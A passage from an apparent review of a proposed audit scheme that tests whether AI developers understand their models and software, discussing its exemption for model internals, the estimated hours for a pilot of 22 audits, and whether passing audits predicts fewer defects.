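The exemption for a model's internal workings is reasonable, because nobody can yet fully explain them. But it means an audit mostly tests whether developers understand the software and experiments around a model, not whether they understand why the model produces its outputs. The bank's developers would have to know about any errors their tests had revealed. If nobody had tested firms with overdue tax, the team could pass without knowing that the model overlooks overdue tax. The bank would still need to test whether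 people can predict the model's recommendations.

The exemption also ties the standard for understanding AI models to what "prevails in the industry", so this part of the standard would drop if developers everywhere came to understand their models less well.

### Cost and defects

For a pilot of 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 per audit, and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time staff spend training the auditors and giving them access. At the planned rate of two audits a week, 32 audits would take five weeks longer and bring the auditors' total to roughly 1,400 hours. A leading AI company could easily spare these hours, but few independent auditors have the expertise, and those who depend on the company for money or access may hesitate to fail it. The largest burden could be delayed releases, which the pilot would not measure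 because failing one of its audits has no consequences.

It is also unclear whether work that passes has fewer defects. In another fictional case, an engineer sees a suspicious test result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. He can't justify leaving out the first, but he passes because he can explain what he did and recognises what he doesn't know. Bodkin and colleagues treat the omission as an error of scientific judgement, which the auditors address with recommendations. Separating judgement from understanding keeps the audit focused on understanding, but it also allows a team to pass with a flawed analysis.

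The pilot would measure how often auditors agree, how long audits take and how many gaps they find. It could not show whether passing predicts fewer defects, because at a failure rate of 10% only about two of the 22 contributions would fail. Even with many more audits, the teams that passed might have fewer defects because they were more careful or had easier projects. A company could instead randomly choose which teams are subject to audits, then count the serious defects in every team's work over the following year. This would also show whether developers understand their code better when they know an auditor might ask about it.
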